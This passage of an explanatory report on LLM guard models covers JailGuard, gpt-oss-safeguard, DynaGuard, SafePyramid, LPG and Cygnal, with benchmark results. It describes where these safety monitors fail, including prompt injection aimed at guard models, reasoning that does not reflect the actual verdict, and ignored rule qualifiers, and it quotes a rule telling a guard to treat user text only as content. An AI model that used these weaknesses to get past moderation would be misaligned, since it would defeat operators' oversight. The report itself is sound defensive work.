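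The retest also has weaknesses. The researchers who ran it were comparing JailGuard with new detectors of their own, and they acknowledge that they may not have configured JailGuard optimally. They describe only its divergence test and don't mention the rule that flags a prompt when every answer is a refusal. If they left that rule out, attacks that the target model consistently refused would have counted as misses, even though users would have received nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues had excluded such attacks from their own dataset by keeping only those that worked. For each kind of test, the original and retest recall figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing. The false positive rates are easier to compare, and they rose on both newer models.

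The study's own detectors compare the target model's activations at the end of the prompt with stored examples of attacks and harmless prompts, so they need no extra answers. On LLaVA, one of them reached 92.0% accuracy with a false positive rate of 10.1%, and added about 4% to the time the model takes to process the prompt. Unlike JailGuard, these detectors need access to the model's internals. They also need labelled attacks, which JailGuard's developers used only to choose its settings.

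JailGuard also depends on the target model's training to refuse, so it gives less protection to models with weaker training. Zhang and colleagues exclude models without such training from its scope, because those models comply with a harmful request however it is worded. In a trial on 100 attacks, each mutator caught 2% to 13% more when the stronger model GPT-4o answered the variants instead of GPT-3.5. In the retest, one kind of attack defeated LLaVA so consistently that its answers to the variants did not disagree.

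## Judging text against a supplied policy: gpt-oss-safeguard

JailGuard relies on refusals the target model learned in training, so it can't enforce a rule the model wasn't trained to follow. A film forum that wants to ban spoilers needs a guard that can apply the forum's own rule. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware.

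### How the model uses a policy

Each request to the model contains a policy and a text to classify. The text can be a user's message, a target model's answer or a whole conversation. The model first writes its reasoning, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies. The two parts arrive separately, so the operator's software can act on the label and store the reasoning for review. The operator can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

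The model receives the current policy with every text, so an edit to the policy takes effect on the next request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which needs retraining when the policy changes.

OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models by further training gpt-oss, its general open-weight models. It had developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its label matched the correct judgement of human experts. The training was meant to teach Safety Reasoner to reach a verdict from any policy it was given.

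According to Microsoft's catalogue page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller model has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. The larger one uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. This keeps the computation per token low, but the reasoning adds tokens to every verdict.

### How to write a policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy with four parts.

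1. Instructions for the task and the form of the answer
2. Definitions of the key terms
3. Criteria that separate violations from permitted content
4. Four to six short examples near the boundary, some violating and some permitted

In OpenAI's early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, though the model could give reasonable results with about 10,000. A very short policy lacks detail, and a very long one may confuse the model. The guide advises against words such as "usually" because they make it unclear when an exception applies. A policy should also specify which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

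Small differences in a policy's wording can change the verdict. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that a rule against attempting an action differs from a rule against completing it. An AI agent that tries to delete a file and fails has broken only the first rule.

One request can include several policies, but OpenAI found that adding policies caused "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of guards that accept custom policies, also found that scores improved when guards judged one rule at a time. However, checking ten rules separately takes ten requests.

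### A spoiler policy for a film forum

Following the guide's structure, the film forum could write this policy:

> INSTRUCTIONS: Judge the post under this policy. Return exactly one character: 0, 1 or 2.
>
> DEFINITIONS: A spoiler is a statement that reveals how a film ends or who committed the crime in it. A new film is one released less than 90 days before the post. A warning is the word "spoiler" in the post's title.
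>
> VIOLATES (1): The post contains a spoiler for a new film and has no warning.
>
> ALLOWED (0): The post has a warning, concerns an older film, or gives an opinion without revealing or hinting at the ending or the culprit.
>
> SEND TO A MODERATOR (2): The post has no warning and hints at the ending or the culprit of a new film without stating it.
>
> Return only 0, 1 or 2.
>
> EXAMPLES (all without a warning):
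> "The gardener did it." New film. Answer: 1
> "The last scene made me cry." New film. Answer: 0
> "Watch the gardener's hands in the first scene." New film. Answer: 2
> "The captain goes down with the ship." Film from 1998. Answer: 0

This policy is shorter than the recommended length, so there is room to add harder cases, such as a film based on a well-known book. The model may not have a film's release date, so the forum's software has to send it, and the date of the post, along with the text.

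Suppose a member writes, without a warning, "The lighthouse keeper survives" about a film released five months ago. The post reveals the ending, but the policy treats films as new for only 90 days, so the correct label is 0. The moderators then raise the limit to 365 days. The table shows the correct labels before and after the edit.

| Post without a warning | Age of the film | 90-day rule | 365-day rule |
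|---|---|---|---|
| "The gardener did it." | One week | 1 | 1 |
| "The last scene made me cry." | One week | 0 | 0 |
| "Watch the gardener's hands in the first scene." | One week | 2 | 2 |
| "The lighthouse keeper survives." | Five months | 0 | 1 |
| "The captain goes down with the ship." | Released in 1998 | 0 | 0 |

Only the label for the lighthouse film changes, and the model's parameters stay the same. But an edit can make the policy contradict itself. If the moderators extended the rule to films of any age, they would also have to change the answer in the 1998 example.

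The model can still apply a clear policy wrongly, so the forum should test each edit. The guide suggests running a revised policy on sample content before adopting it. The moderators could label last month's posts under both versions and examine every post whose label changed. A changed label on a post about a week-old film would be an error, because the edit doesn't affect new films.

This policy produces a label without a score, so the forum has no threshold to adjust. The forum can make the guard stricter by rewriting a rule or by hiding posts labelled 2 until a moderator checks them. The guide shows an output format with a confidence field, but the model fills it with a word such as "high", not a measured probability.

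### Getting every policy right at once

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from three tests. The first used OpenAI's own data and supplied several policies with each text. A model got credit for a text only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy. The other two used public datasets and measured F1.

| Model | Texts with every policy correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
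|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

A score of 46.3% doesn't mean that the model gets most of its individual judgements wrong. If a model makes ten independent judgements and each has a 93% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is

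0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 48%.

OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it supplied with each text. If it supplied ten and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy per judgement, and gpt-oss-120b's 32.5% to 89.4%. The gap of about 14 percentage points on the strict measure could therefore come from a gap of about three points per judgement.

Real errors are probably not independent, because a text that is hard to judge under one policy may be hard under a similar one. With ten policies, the average accuracy per judgement could be anywhere from 46.3%, if the model got every policy wrong on each text it failed, to 94.6%, if it made only one error on each. An operator with a single policy can't work out an expected error rate from this test.

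The comparison with gpt-oss is more informative, because each pair of models started from the same parameters. The extra training raised the score by 13.8 percentage points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. The smaller model beat gpt-5-thinking, a much more general OpenAI model, by only 0.4 points. OpenAI gives no sample size for this test, so chance could explain that lead.

The policies in this test were also OpenAI's own. If the models were trained on similar policies, their scores may overstate how well they would apply an unfamiliar one, such as the policy on spoilers.

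### The two public datasets

On the public datasets, the extra training raised F1 by only 0.025 to 0.042. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for the 2022 moderation dataset, adapting one to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies. Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than the open models on ToxicChat. On the 2022 dataset, the difference between Safety Reasoner and the open models was not statistically significant.

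*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores for other guards on datasets with the same names. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.797 on the moderation dataset but only 0.531 on ToxicChat. GuardReasoner-8B, which also writes out its reasoning before a verdict, scored 0.720 and 0.788. The gpt-oss-safeguard models score higher on both, but OpenAI chose the policies it supplied and may have prepared the data differently. The scores suggest that the models are competitive on familiar kinds of harm, but don't establish that they are better.

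### A test with a company's own rules

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested the smaller model on a task closer to the forum's, where the operator writes its own rules. The guard had to stop programmers from sending passwords, personal data or confidential information to an AI coding assistant, and to catch prompt injections aimed at the guard itself. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, so the test was not independent.

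The policy has 106 lines and about 1,200 tokens, roughly twice the length OpenAI recommends. On 927 test prompts, the guard blocked or sent for review 355 of the 368 sensitive ones, a recall of 96.5%. It wrongly flagged 17 of the 559 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 3.0%. The median check took 0.67 seconds, but 5% of checks took about 2.4 seconds or longer.

The researchers improved the policy by adding about ten lines, which took about 15 minutes. One new rule required the guard to block test passwords that follow a real format. They wrote and revised the policy using separate prompts, and none of the templates for those prompts appeared in the final test. Even so, prompts made from templates are probably less varied than those a company's programmers would write.

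Park and colleagues also replaced the policy while keeping the same model and test prompts.

| Text supplied as the policy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy in ordinary language | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| The same content in JSON, a structured data format | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| A one-line instruction to classify the prompt | 60.1% | 1.6% |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 59.2% | 13.8% |

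Replacing the policy with a one-line instruction lowered recall by 36 percentage points. But the model still flagged about 60% of the sensitive prompts when it had no definition of "sensitive", so its training must also influence its verdicts. This could cause problems for an operator whose policy permits something the model has learned to treat as harmful.

The evidence that ordinary language works better than JSON is less clear. Park and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90.7% for the JSON version, but its recall and false positive rate imply about 96%, close to the ordinary-language version's 96.8%. The discrepancy may arise because the false positive rate leaves out harmless prompts that the guard sent for review.

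About 10% of the answers were not valid JSON, the output format the policy specified. The guard is designed to block a prompt whenever this happens, but in the test a backup program extracted the labels from those answers. If the guard had blocked those prompts, and the invalid answers had been spread evenly across the test, the false positive rate would have been about 13%. OpenAI's guide recommends stating the output format near the start of the policy and repeating it before the examples.

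Other general models can use the same policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 1.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B had 64.1% and 14.7%. The researchers probably refined the policy on gpt-oss-safeguard, their main model, which would favour it in this comparison. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a guard built on the ordinary gpt-oss-20b had the best overall scores in a comparison that included gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The CourtGuard researchers developed the winning guard themselves, but the result suggests that a guard can follow supplied policies without special training.

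### Instructions inside the text

A guard model that reads a policy can be a target of prompt injection, because the text it reviews may contain instructions meant for it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models to prioritize the operator's instructions, which include the policy, over those in the user's message. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model output a phrase that the operator had forbidden. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b passed 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b.

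OpenAI doesn't know why the new models did worse. It tested them as chatbots, not as classifiers, so the scores don't measure how often an instruction in a text would change its label. The scores are still a reason for operators to include texts containing instructions in their own tests. The policy in PolicyGuard includes an instruction to treat the user's message only as content to classify.

### How OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner

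OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. The first is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. In Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the trained classifiers also did better than a larger model working from instructions. OpenAI recommends its models for new or changing harms, subtle subjects, and cases where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. The film forum is probably one of these cases, because it is unlikely to have thousands of labelled spoilers.

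The second limit is that reasoning takes time and computation, so OpenAI restricts its use of Safety Reasoner. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the content for Safety Reasoner to examine. In some other cases, Safety Reasoner runs separately from the conversation so that the user doesn't wait for its result. If Safety Reasoner finds a problem, OpenAI can still intervene, but the user may already have seen some of the unsafe answer. For image generation and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner checks outputs in stages and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

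When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and relatively extensive checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. For some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation, equivalent to adding about 19% to the computation for everything else. Anthropic estimates about 1% for its latest classifiers, but they cover fewer subjects.

The film forum could save computation by using ordinary software for the simple parts of its policy. A program can check a film's age and look for the word "spoiler" in the post's title, probably more reliably than a language model can. It would then send gpt-oss-safeguard only the posts that discuss new films without a warning. The model would only have to decide whether a post reveals or hints at the ending or the culprit.

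### Whether the reasoning explains the verdict

OpenAI promotes the displayed reasoning as a way for developers to understand the model's decisions, but warns in its technical report that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. For example, the model might justify removing a forum post by citing a ban on plot summaries when the forum's policy contains no such ban. OpenAI did not directly train the models to produce a particular kind of reasoning, because it wants the reasoning to remain useful for monitoring, so the reasoning is unrestricted and can contain these errors.

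A moderator can find an invented rule by checking the policy. The label may also contradict the reasoning. Wang, Chu and colleagues found guards that identified a harmful request in their reasoning and then labelled it safe, and guards that did the reverse. F1 was lower on texts where the policy, reasoning and label were less consistent with one another. The researchers did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but operators can look for such contradictions by comparing its stored reasoning with its labels.

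It is harder to detect reasoning that sounds correct but had no effect on the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model twice on 127,465 examples, once with written reasoning and once with labels alone. Average F1 was about 0.814 both times. When Na had a reasoning guard produce new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of them. Na concludes that the guard usually determines the verdict first and then generates reasoning to justify it.

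Stable verdicts are weak evidence for this conclusion, because sound reasoning should also lead to the same answer each time. Na's probe of the guard's activations provides stronger evidence. It estimated the average probability of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict, although the estimates for individual texts could have changed without moving the average.

The finding may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard. Na studied tasks with fixed kinds of harm, using GuardReasoner, which learned from reasoning written to support known labels. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that require several steps. The spoiler policy is a simple example, because the model has to identify a spoiler, calculate the film's age and check for a warning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning guards generally don't test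 whether the guards' explanations reflect the real basis for their verdicts.

The guide also suggests asking for a short rationale in the final answer. In its example the label comes first, so the rationale can't have influenced the label. The guide claims that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements to support this.

An operator can test whether a rule affects the verdict without relying on the model's explanation. The forum could submit the same post twice, first with a release date of last week and then with one in 1998, and the label should change from 1 to 0. If it doesn't, the model isn't applying the rule about a film's age, even if its reasoning cites that rule. Feng and colleagues use similar pairs to train their guards, changing either the policy or the recorded behaviour while keeping the other fixed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores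 image guards on whether they judge a picture correctly when only the policy changes.

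## Smaller models trained to follow changing rules: DynaGuard

A guard that writes out its reasoning, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, takes longer to reach a verdict. DynaGuard, a family of guards from September 2025, can apply a written policy with or without writing out its reasoning. Its models have 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 21 billion for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for such a guard with the case of Air Canada. A tribunal held the airline responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, and a fixed classifier has no category for unauthorised refunds.

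### Making the training policies

The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand and used three language models to expand them to 5,000. One rule forbids discounts, and another allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. The researchers removed ambiguous rules, then grouped the rest by theme into policies and had a language model reword them. This produced 40,000 different policies. Most have a few rules, but the longest have more than 80.

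For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a user and a company's chatbot. To vary the conversations, the researchers gave the model invented details, such as the company's industry and the user's job and hobbies. They also specified whether the chatbot should follow or break the rules and whether the user should behave normally or try to trick it.

GPT-4o then checked each conversation against one rule at a time. A conversation fails if it breaks any rule in the policy. DynaGuard has to judge the whole policy at once, which is harder than the single-rule judgments used to produce its labels. Three people checked 743 of the more difficult examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

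Hoover and colleagues call the dataset DynaBench. Its test set has 543 conversations, each planned individually by people. None of the test rules appear in the training set, and the test policies are longer, with a median of ten rules compared with four in the training policies. In one example, the policy bans tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a seashell shop in the Cayman Islands. The correct label is a pass, but a guard that only matched words might flag it.

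### Two training stages and two ways to answer

DynaGuard starts from Qwen3, a family of general open models. In the first stage, the researchers trained it on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 from four ordinary safety datasets, whose harm categories they rewrote as short policies. For rules *r*, a conversation *x* and the correct label *y*, this stage minimises

loss = −log *P*(*y* | *r*, *x*).

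For a third of the examples, the model also learns to write reasoning *t* before the label, and the loss becomes −log *P*(*t*, *y* | *r*, *x*). Training on both kinds of example teaches the model to answer with or without writing its reasoning first.

The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, applied to 11,000 examples. The model writes eight answers to the same example, and each receives a reward *R*. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

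advantage = (*R* − average *R*) ÷ standard deviation of *R*

Suppose six of eight answers have the correct label and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns almost nothing from the example.

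The operator chooses the type of answer by adding a marker at the start of the model's output. One marker makes the model reason before giving its verdict, and another makes it output "pass" or "fail" immediately. The operator can also request an explanation after a quick verdict.

### Scores on new rules and ordinary harms

Hoover and colleagues compared DynaGuard with GPT-4o-mini, the original Qwen3 model and five existing guards. The table gives F1 on DynaBench and average F1 on six ordinary safety tests.

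| Model | DynaBench | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 0.731 | 0.811 |
| DynaGuard-8B, quick verdict | 0.725 | 0.796 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 0.720 | 0.790 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 0.652 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.607 | 0.688 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.382 | 0.540 |
| NemoGuard | 0.237 | 0.723 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 0.220 | 0.815 |
| WildGuard | 0.209 | 0.800 |
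| Llama Guard 3 | 0.131 | 0.721 |

Most of the existing guards did well on familiar harms and badly on business rules. Part of the gap may come from how they received the rules. Llama Guard 3, for example, got the whole policy as one extra harm category. WildGuard's DynaBench score had a standard deviation of 0.186 between runs, almost as large as the score, so the unfamiliar format may have made its answers erratic. DynaGuard had an advantage on the safety tests because it was trained on data from the same collections as three of the six tests.

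A further experiment with Qwen3-4B gives clearer evidence that training on varied policies helps, because the starting model stays the same.

| Training data | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on WildGuard's safety test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary safety data | 0.333 | 0.796 |
| DynaBench | 0.754 | 0.680 |
| Half of each, with twice as many first-stage examples | 0.718 | 0.745 |

Training on safety data barely improved the model's ability to follow other rules. Training on DynaBench improved both scores, even though DynaBench contains no list of ordinary harms.

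Adding written reasoning and reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B's training barely changed its DynaBench score, which was 0.759 after training on labels alone and 0.754 with the additions. The same additions raised its score on WildGuard's test from 0.532 to 0.680. Na expected reasoning to help more with custom policies than with fixed kinds of harm, but in this experiment it helped more with the fixed kinds.

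Hoover and colleagues also tested whether DynaGuard's explanations could help another model correct its answers. They gave Ministral-8B 541 tasks with precise instructions, such as a required format, and used the instructions as DynaGuard's policy. DynaGuard caught 157 of the 232 answers that broke an instruction, a recall of 67.7%, and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 correct ones, a false positive rate of 13.9%. Ministral then rewrote the flagged answers using the explanations, and its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guards produced no improvement. At these rates, if 1% of answers broke an instruction, about 5% of DynaGuard's alarms would be correct.

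### Naming every broken rule

DynaGuard gives one verdict for the whole policy, so the verdict can be correct for the wrong reason. *SafePyramid*, a test published in June 2026 by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, requires models to list every rule that a conversation breaks. It has 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, such as privacy and academic integrity. Each comes with three policies, one per difficulty level.

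Suppose a reader tells the library's chatbot that she has finished a detective novel. She asks who the culprit was and asks it to suggest a similar book for her ten-year-old son. The chatbot answers that the gardener did it, then recommends a book and names its author. The table shows how rules like those in the test's first two levels would apply.

| Rule | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not reveal a novel's culprit. | Broken | Waived by rule 4 |
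| 2. Name the author of any book you recommend. | Followed | Broken because of rule 5 |
| 3. Do not give the page that reveals the culprit. | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| 4. If the reader has finished the novel, rule 1 is waived, but you must give a warning first. | Not in the policy | Broken |
| 5. If the book is for a child, rule 2 also requires its reading age. | Not in the policy | Makes rule 2 stricter |

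At level 0, each rule can be judged separately. Rule 3 is a distractor, meaning a rule that shares the conversation's topic but doesn't apply to anything the chatbot did. About half of the level 0 rules are distractors. The correct answer at this level is rule 1.

Level 1 adds exceptions, such as rule 4, and conditions that make another rule stricter, such as rule 5. The correct answer is now rules 2 and 4.

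Level 2 uses the same kinds of rule but states them in invented terms. For example, a policy might define a "last-leaf fact" as one that a novel first reveals in its final chapter, and give a reader "closed standing" once she says she has finished the book. If the rule forbids giving last-leaf facts to readers without closed standing, the chatbot can give her one without breaking it. A guard that relied on the usual meaning of "spoiler" might still flag the answer.

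### How scores change from level to level

The researchers tested ten general models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Hunyuan HY3 Preview, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, GLM-5.1 and Grok 4.3. They also tested five guards that accept custom policies. Only the two gpt-oss-safeguard models could output a list of broken rules, so the other three guards judged one rule at a time. (AdaGuard, a later guard from Feng and colleagues, can also list broken rules, after a single analysis of the policy and conversation.)

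The table gives the share of conversations for which a model identified exactly the right set of rules.

| Model | Rules supplied | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All together | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | All together | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | All together | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All together | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
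| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | All together | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | One at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ShieldLM-14B | One at a time | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

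The policies also get longer, from an average of 16.1 rules at level 0 to 28.7 at level 1 and 33.0 at level 2. More rules mean more chances for error, as in OpenAI's test with several policies. If GPT-5.5 made independent errors at its level 0 rate, its expected score at level 1 would be

0.54<sup>28.7/16.1</sup> ≈ 33%,

which is close to the measured 35.3%. The same calculation gives 28% for level 2, more than twice the measured 12.9%. Length alone could therefore explain GPT-5.5's first drop but not its second, so the invented terms probably made its judgements less accurate. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the calculation predicts 18% at level 1 instead of the measured 2.0%, so exceptions and conditions probably caused real difficulty.

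Most of that difficulty disappeared when the model judged one rule at a time, and its level 1 score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The researchers supplied each rule with the related parts of the policy already organised. An operator could get some of this benefit, without a separate request for every rule, by writing each exception next to the rule it changes.

DynaGuard's low scores may partly reflect the length of the conversations. They average 12.8 exchanges, while the median in its training set was two.

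Guards with these results could still block many bad conversations. The conversations break about six rules on average, and a guard has to find only one of them to block the text. This may be why gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did much better in the PolicyGuard test, where it had to give a single decision about each prompt. An exact list matters more when a moderator has to tell a user which rules a post broke.

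The scores also leave out conversations that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. Language models determined the correct answers by majority vote. Experts agreed with over 90% of the answers in a sample they reviewed, so labelling errors may account for some of the mismatches. *SafePyramid* has no human scores for comparison.

### Internal steps instead of written reasoning

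Reasoning seems to help with complicated policies. In SafePyramid, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting hardly changed a more lenient measure of its accuracy at level 0, but increased it by 5.5 percentage points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2. Reasoning also makes checks slower. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.24 seconds per check without written reasoning, while the version that reasons in words took 8.4 seconds.

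Their Latent Policy Guardrail, or LPG, published in May 2026, reduces the delay by keeping the reasoning inside the model. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, adds the word to the text and processes the result. LPG skips the word and converts the internal state directly into the next input:

*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Proj(*h<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the internal state after step *t*, *e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the next input, and Proj is a small function learned in training. LPG takes four such steps to analyse the user's intent and six to compare the text with the policy. It then outputs a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

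In training, LPG learns from a teacher model that reasons in words. LPG's internal state just before the verdict has to match the teacher's at the same point. Without this, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. LPG also has to store enough information in its ten steps to reconstruct short summaries of the user's intent and the relevant rules.

Li and colleagues compared it with other guards on GuardSet-X, where one rule decides each label, and on an altered version of DynaBench. They shuffled the rules in half of the DynaBench examples. In 30% of those that violated a rule, they deleted every violated rule and changed the correct label to "safe".

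| Guard | Reasons in words | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, altered DynaBench | F1, altered DynaBench | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | No | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.588 | 0.75 s |
| DynaGuard-4B | No | 81.0% | 59.5% | 0.532 | 0.23 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | No | 81.7% | 71.8% | 0.566 | 1.30 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 77.3% | 65.0% | 0.551 | 8.38 s |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Yes | 63.2% | 57.7% | 0.278 | 4.02 s |

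LPG was more accurate than both guards that reason in words and ran five to eleven times as fast. But its large lead on GuardSet-X is weak evidence that it follows unfamiliar rules better, because its training data included 7,491 examples from that dataset. On the altered DynaBench, LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 percentage points, but it has half as many parameters. On the original DynaBench, DynaGuard-4B had a higher F1 than LPG (0.699 compared with 0.613), though slightly lower accuracy.

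Among versions trained on the same data, accuracy on the altered DynaBench was 68.1% with no internal steps, 72.2% with ten and about 73.1% with full written reasoning. The ten steps gave about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning and took about a fifth of the time.

LPG outputs only the numbers of the rules it flags as broken, with no written reasoning for a moderator to check. Li and colleagues report the accuracy of its verdicts but not how often it identifies the right rule.

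### What goes wrong with plain-language rules

A guard may match a rule's subject and overlook its exact wording. In a sample of GPT-5.5's errors, the SafePyramid researchers found that 54% of those on rules the conversation directly followed or broke came from matching words without checking whether the rule applied. One rule forbade the chatbot from suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. GPT-5.5 marked the rule as broken, even though the chatbot had said that some people might argue AI deserves credit but that it can't be a co-author.

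With distractors, 58% of the errors came from ignoring a qualifier. In one case, a rule banned exact deadlines for deleting biometric data, and GPT-5.5 marked it as broken because the chatbot had suggested deleting the data after an event.

Nobody seems to have measured how often guards misjudge rules that contain words such as "reasonable" or "excessive". The SafePyramid checklist bars such words from exceptions and conditions, and Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from DynaBench. Guards may therefore make more errors on a company's real policy than on either test.

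**Exceptions.** GPT-5.5's most common error with exceptions was applying one when its conditions weren't met, which accounted for 43% of such errors in the sample. In the library example, this would be applying rule 4 to a reader only halfway through the novel. DynaGuard-8B misjudged 60.7% of the DynaBench conversations that focused on rules with several clauses, which is worse than guessing pass or fail at random. This figure is uncertain because the 543 test conversations cover 16 kinds of difficulty, an average of about 34 each.

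**Conflicting rules.** Each exception in SafePyramid identifies the rule it overrides, so the policy makes clear which rule applies. There seems to be no published error rate for policies that contain contradictory rules but don't state which takes priority. OpenAI's guide advises operators to state the priority, but gives no figure for how much this helps.

**Long policies.** On DynaBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell below 50% once policies had more than about 31 rules. DynaGuard-8B stayed above 50% even at 91 rules, the longest policy in the test, but guessing would be right about half the time. *PL-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard that turns policies into logical rules with probabilities, reports that a very detailed policy had the same error rates as a moderately detailed one but took longer to apply.

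**Counting and outside knowledge.** DynaGuard-8B misjudged 53.4% of the conversations that required counting, for example to apply a rule only after a user has said a word four times. It misjudged 73.4% of those that depended on factual knowledge. An operator can use ordinary software to count and send the model the relevant facts with the text, as the film forum does with release dates.

The order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict when none of them depends on its position. Li and colleagues tested guards on GuardSet-X with the rules in different orders. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy stayed at about 77%, though some of its individual verdicts changed.

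Li and colleagues also deleted only the rules that a text had broken, which should change the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave the correct verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Qwen3-4B's figure may overstate its ability, because it misses many violations and so tends to answer "safe" anyway. DynaGuard does depend on having a policy, since its F1 fell from 0.566 to below 0.06 without one, but it often still flagged texts after the rules they broke were deleted. An operator who removes a rule should therefore test texts that only that rule prohibited.

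## A product that reports disguise and rule violations separately: Cygnal

Cygnal, a commercial guard from the AI security company Gray Swan, checks whether a text breaks a policy and whether someone has altered the text's form. It gives the two results in separate parts of its reply, so an operator can treat an oddly formatted request differently from a forbidden one. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard report only whether a text breaks a policy.

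Operators write Cygnal's policies in ordinary language, as they do for gpt-oss-safeguard. Gray Swan's *How Cygnal Works* explains that the application contacts the target model directly. The application also sends the conversation and the ID of the policy to apply to Cygnal at points the operator chooses. Cygnal returns its findings, and the application's own code determines whether to continue, block the text or only record the result.

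### What the reply contains

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `violation` | A score from 0 to 1, higher when a violation is more likely |
| `violated_rules` | The numbers of the broken rules (another field gives their names and wording) |
| `mutation` | True if Cygnal detected "text formatting or mutation" |
| `ipi` | True if Cygnal found a prompt injection in a tool result |
| `observe_violation` | The score for a text that breaks only rules the operator is trying out |
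| `block_message` | The refusal text the operator wrote for the policy |

The violation score covers the whole policy, so an operator can't set different thresholds for rules within it. Gray Swan calls the score a likelihood but doesn't report how often texts with a given score break a rule, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of a violation.

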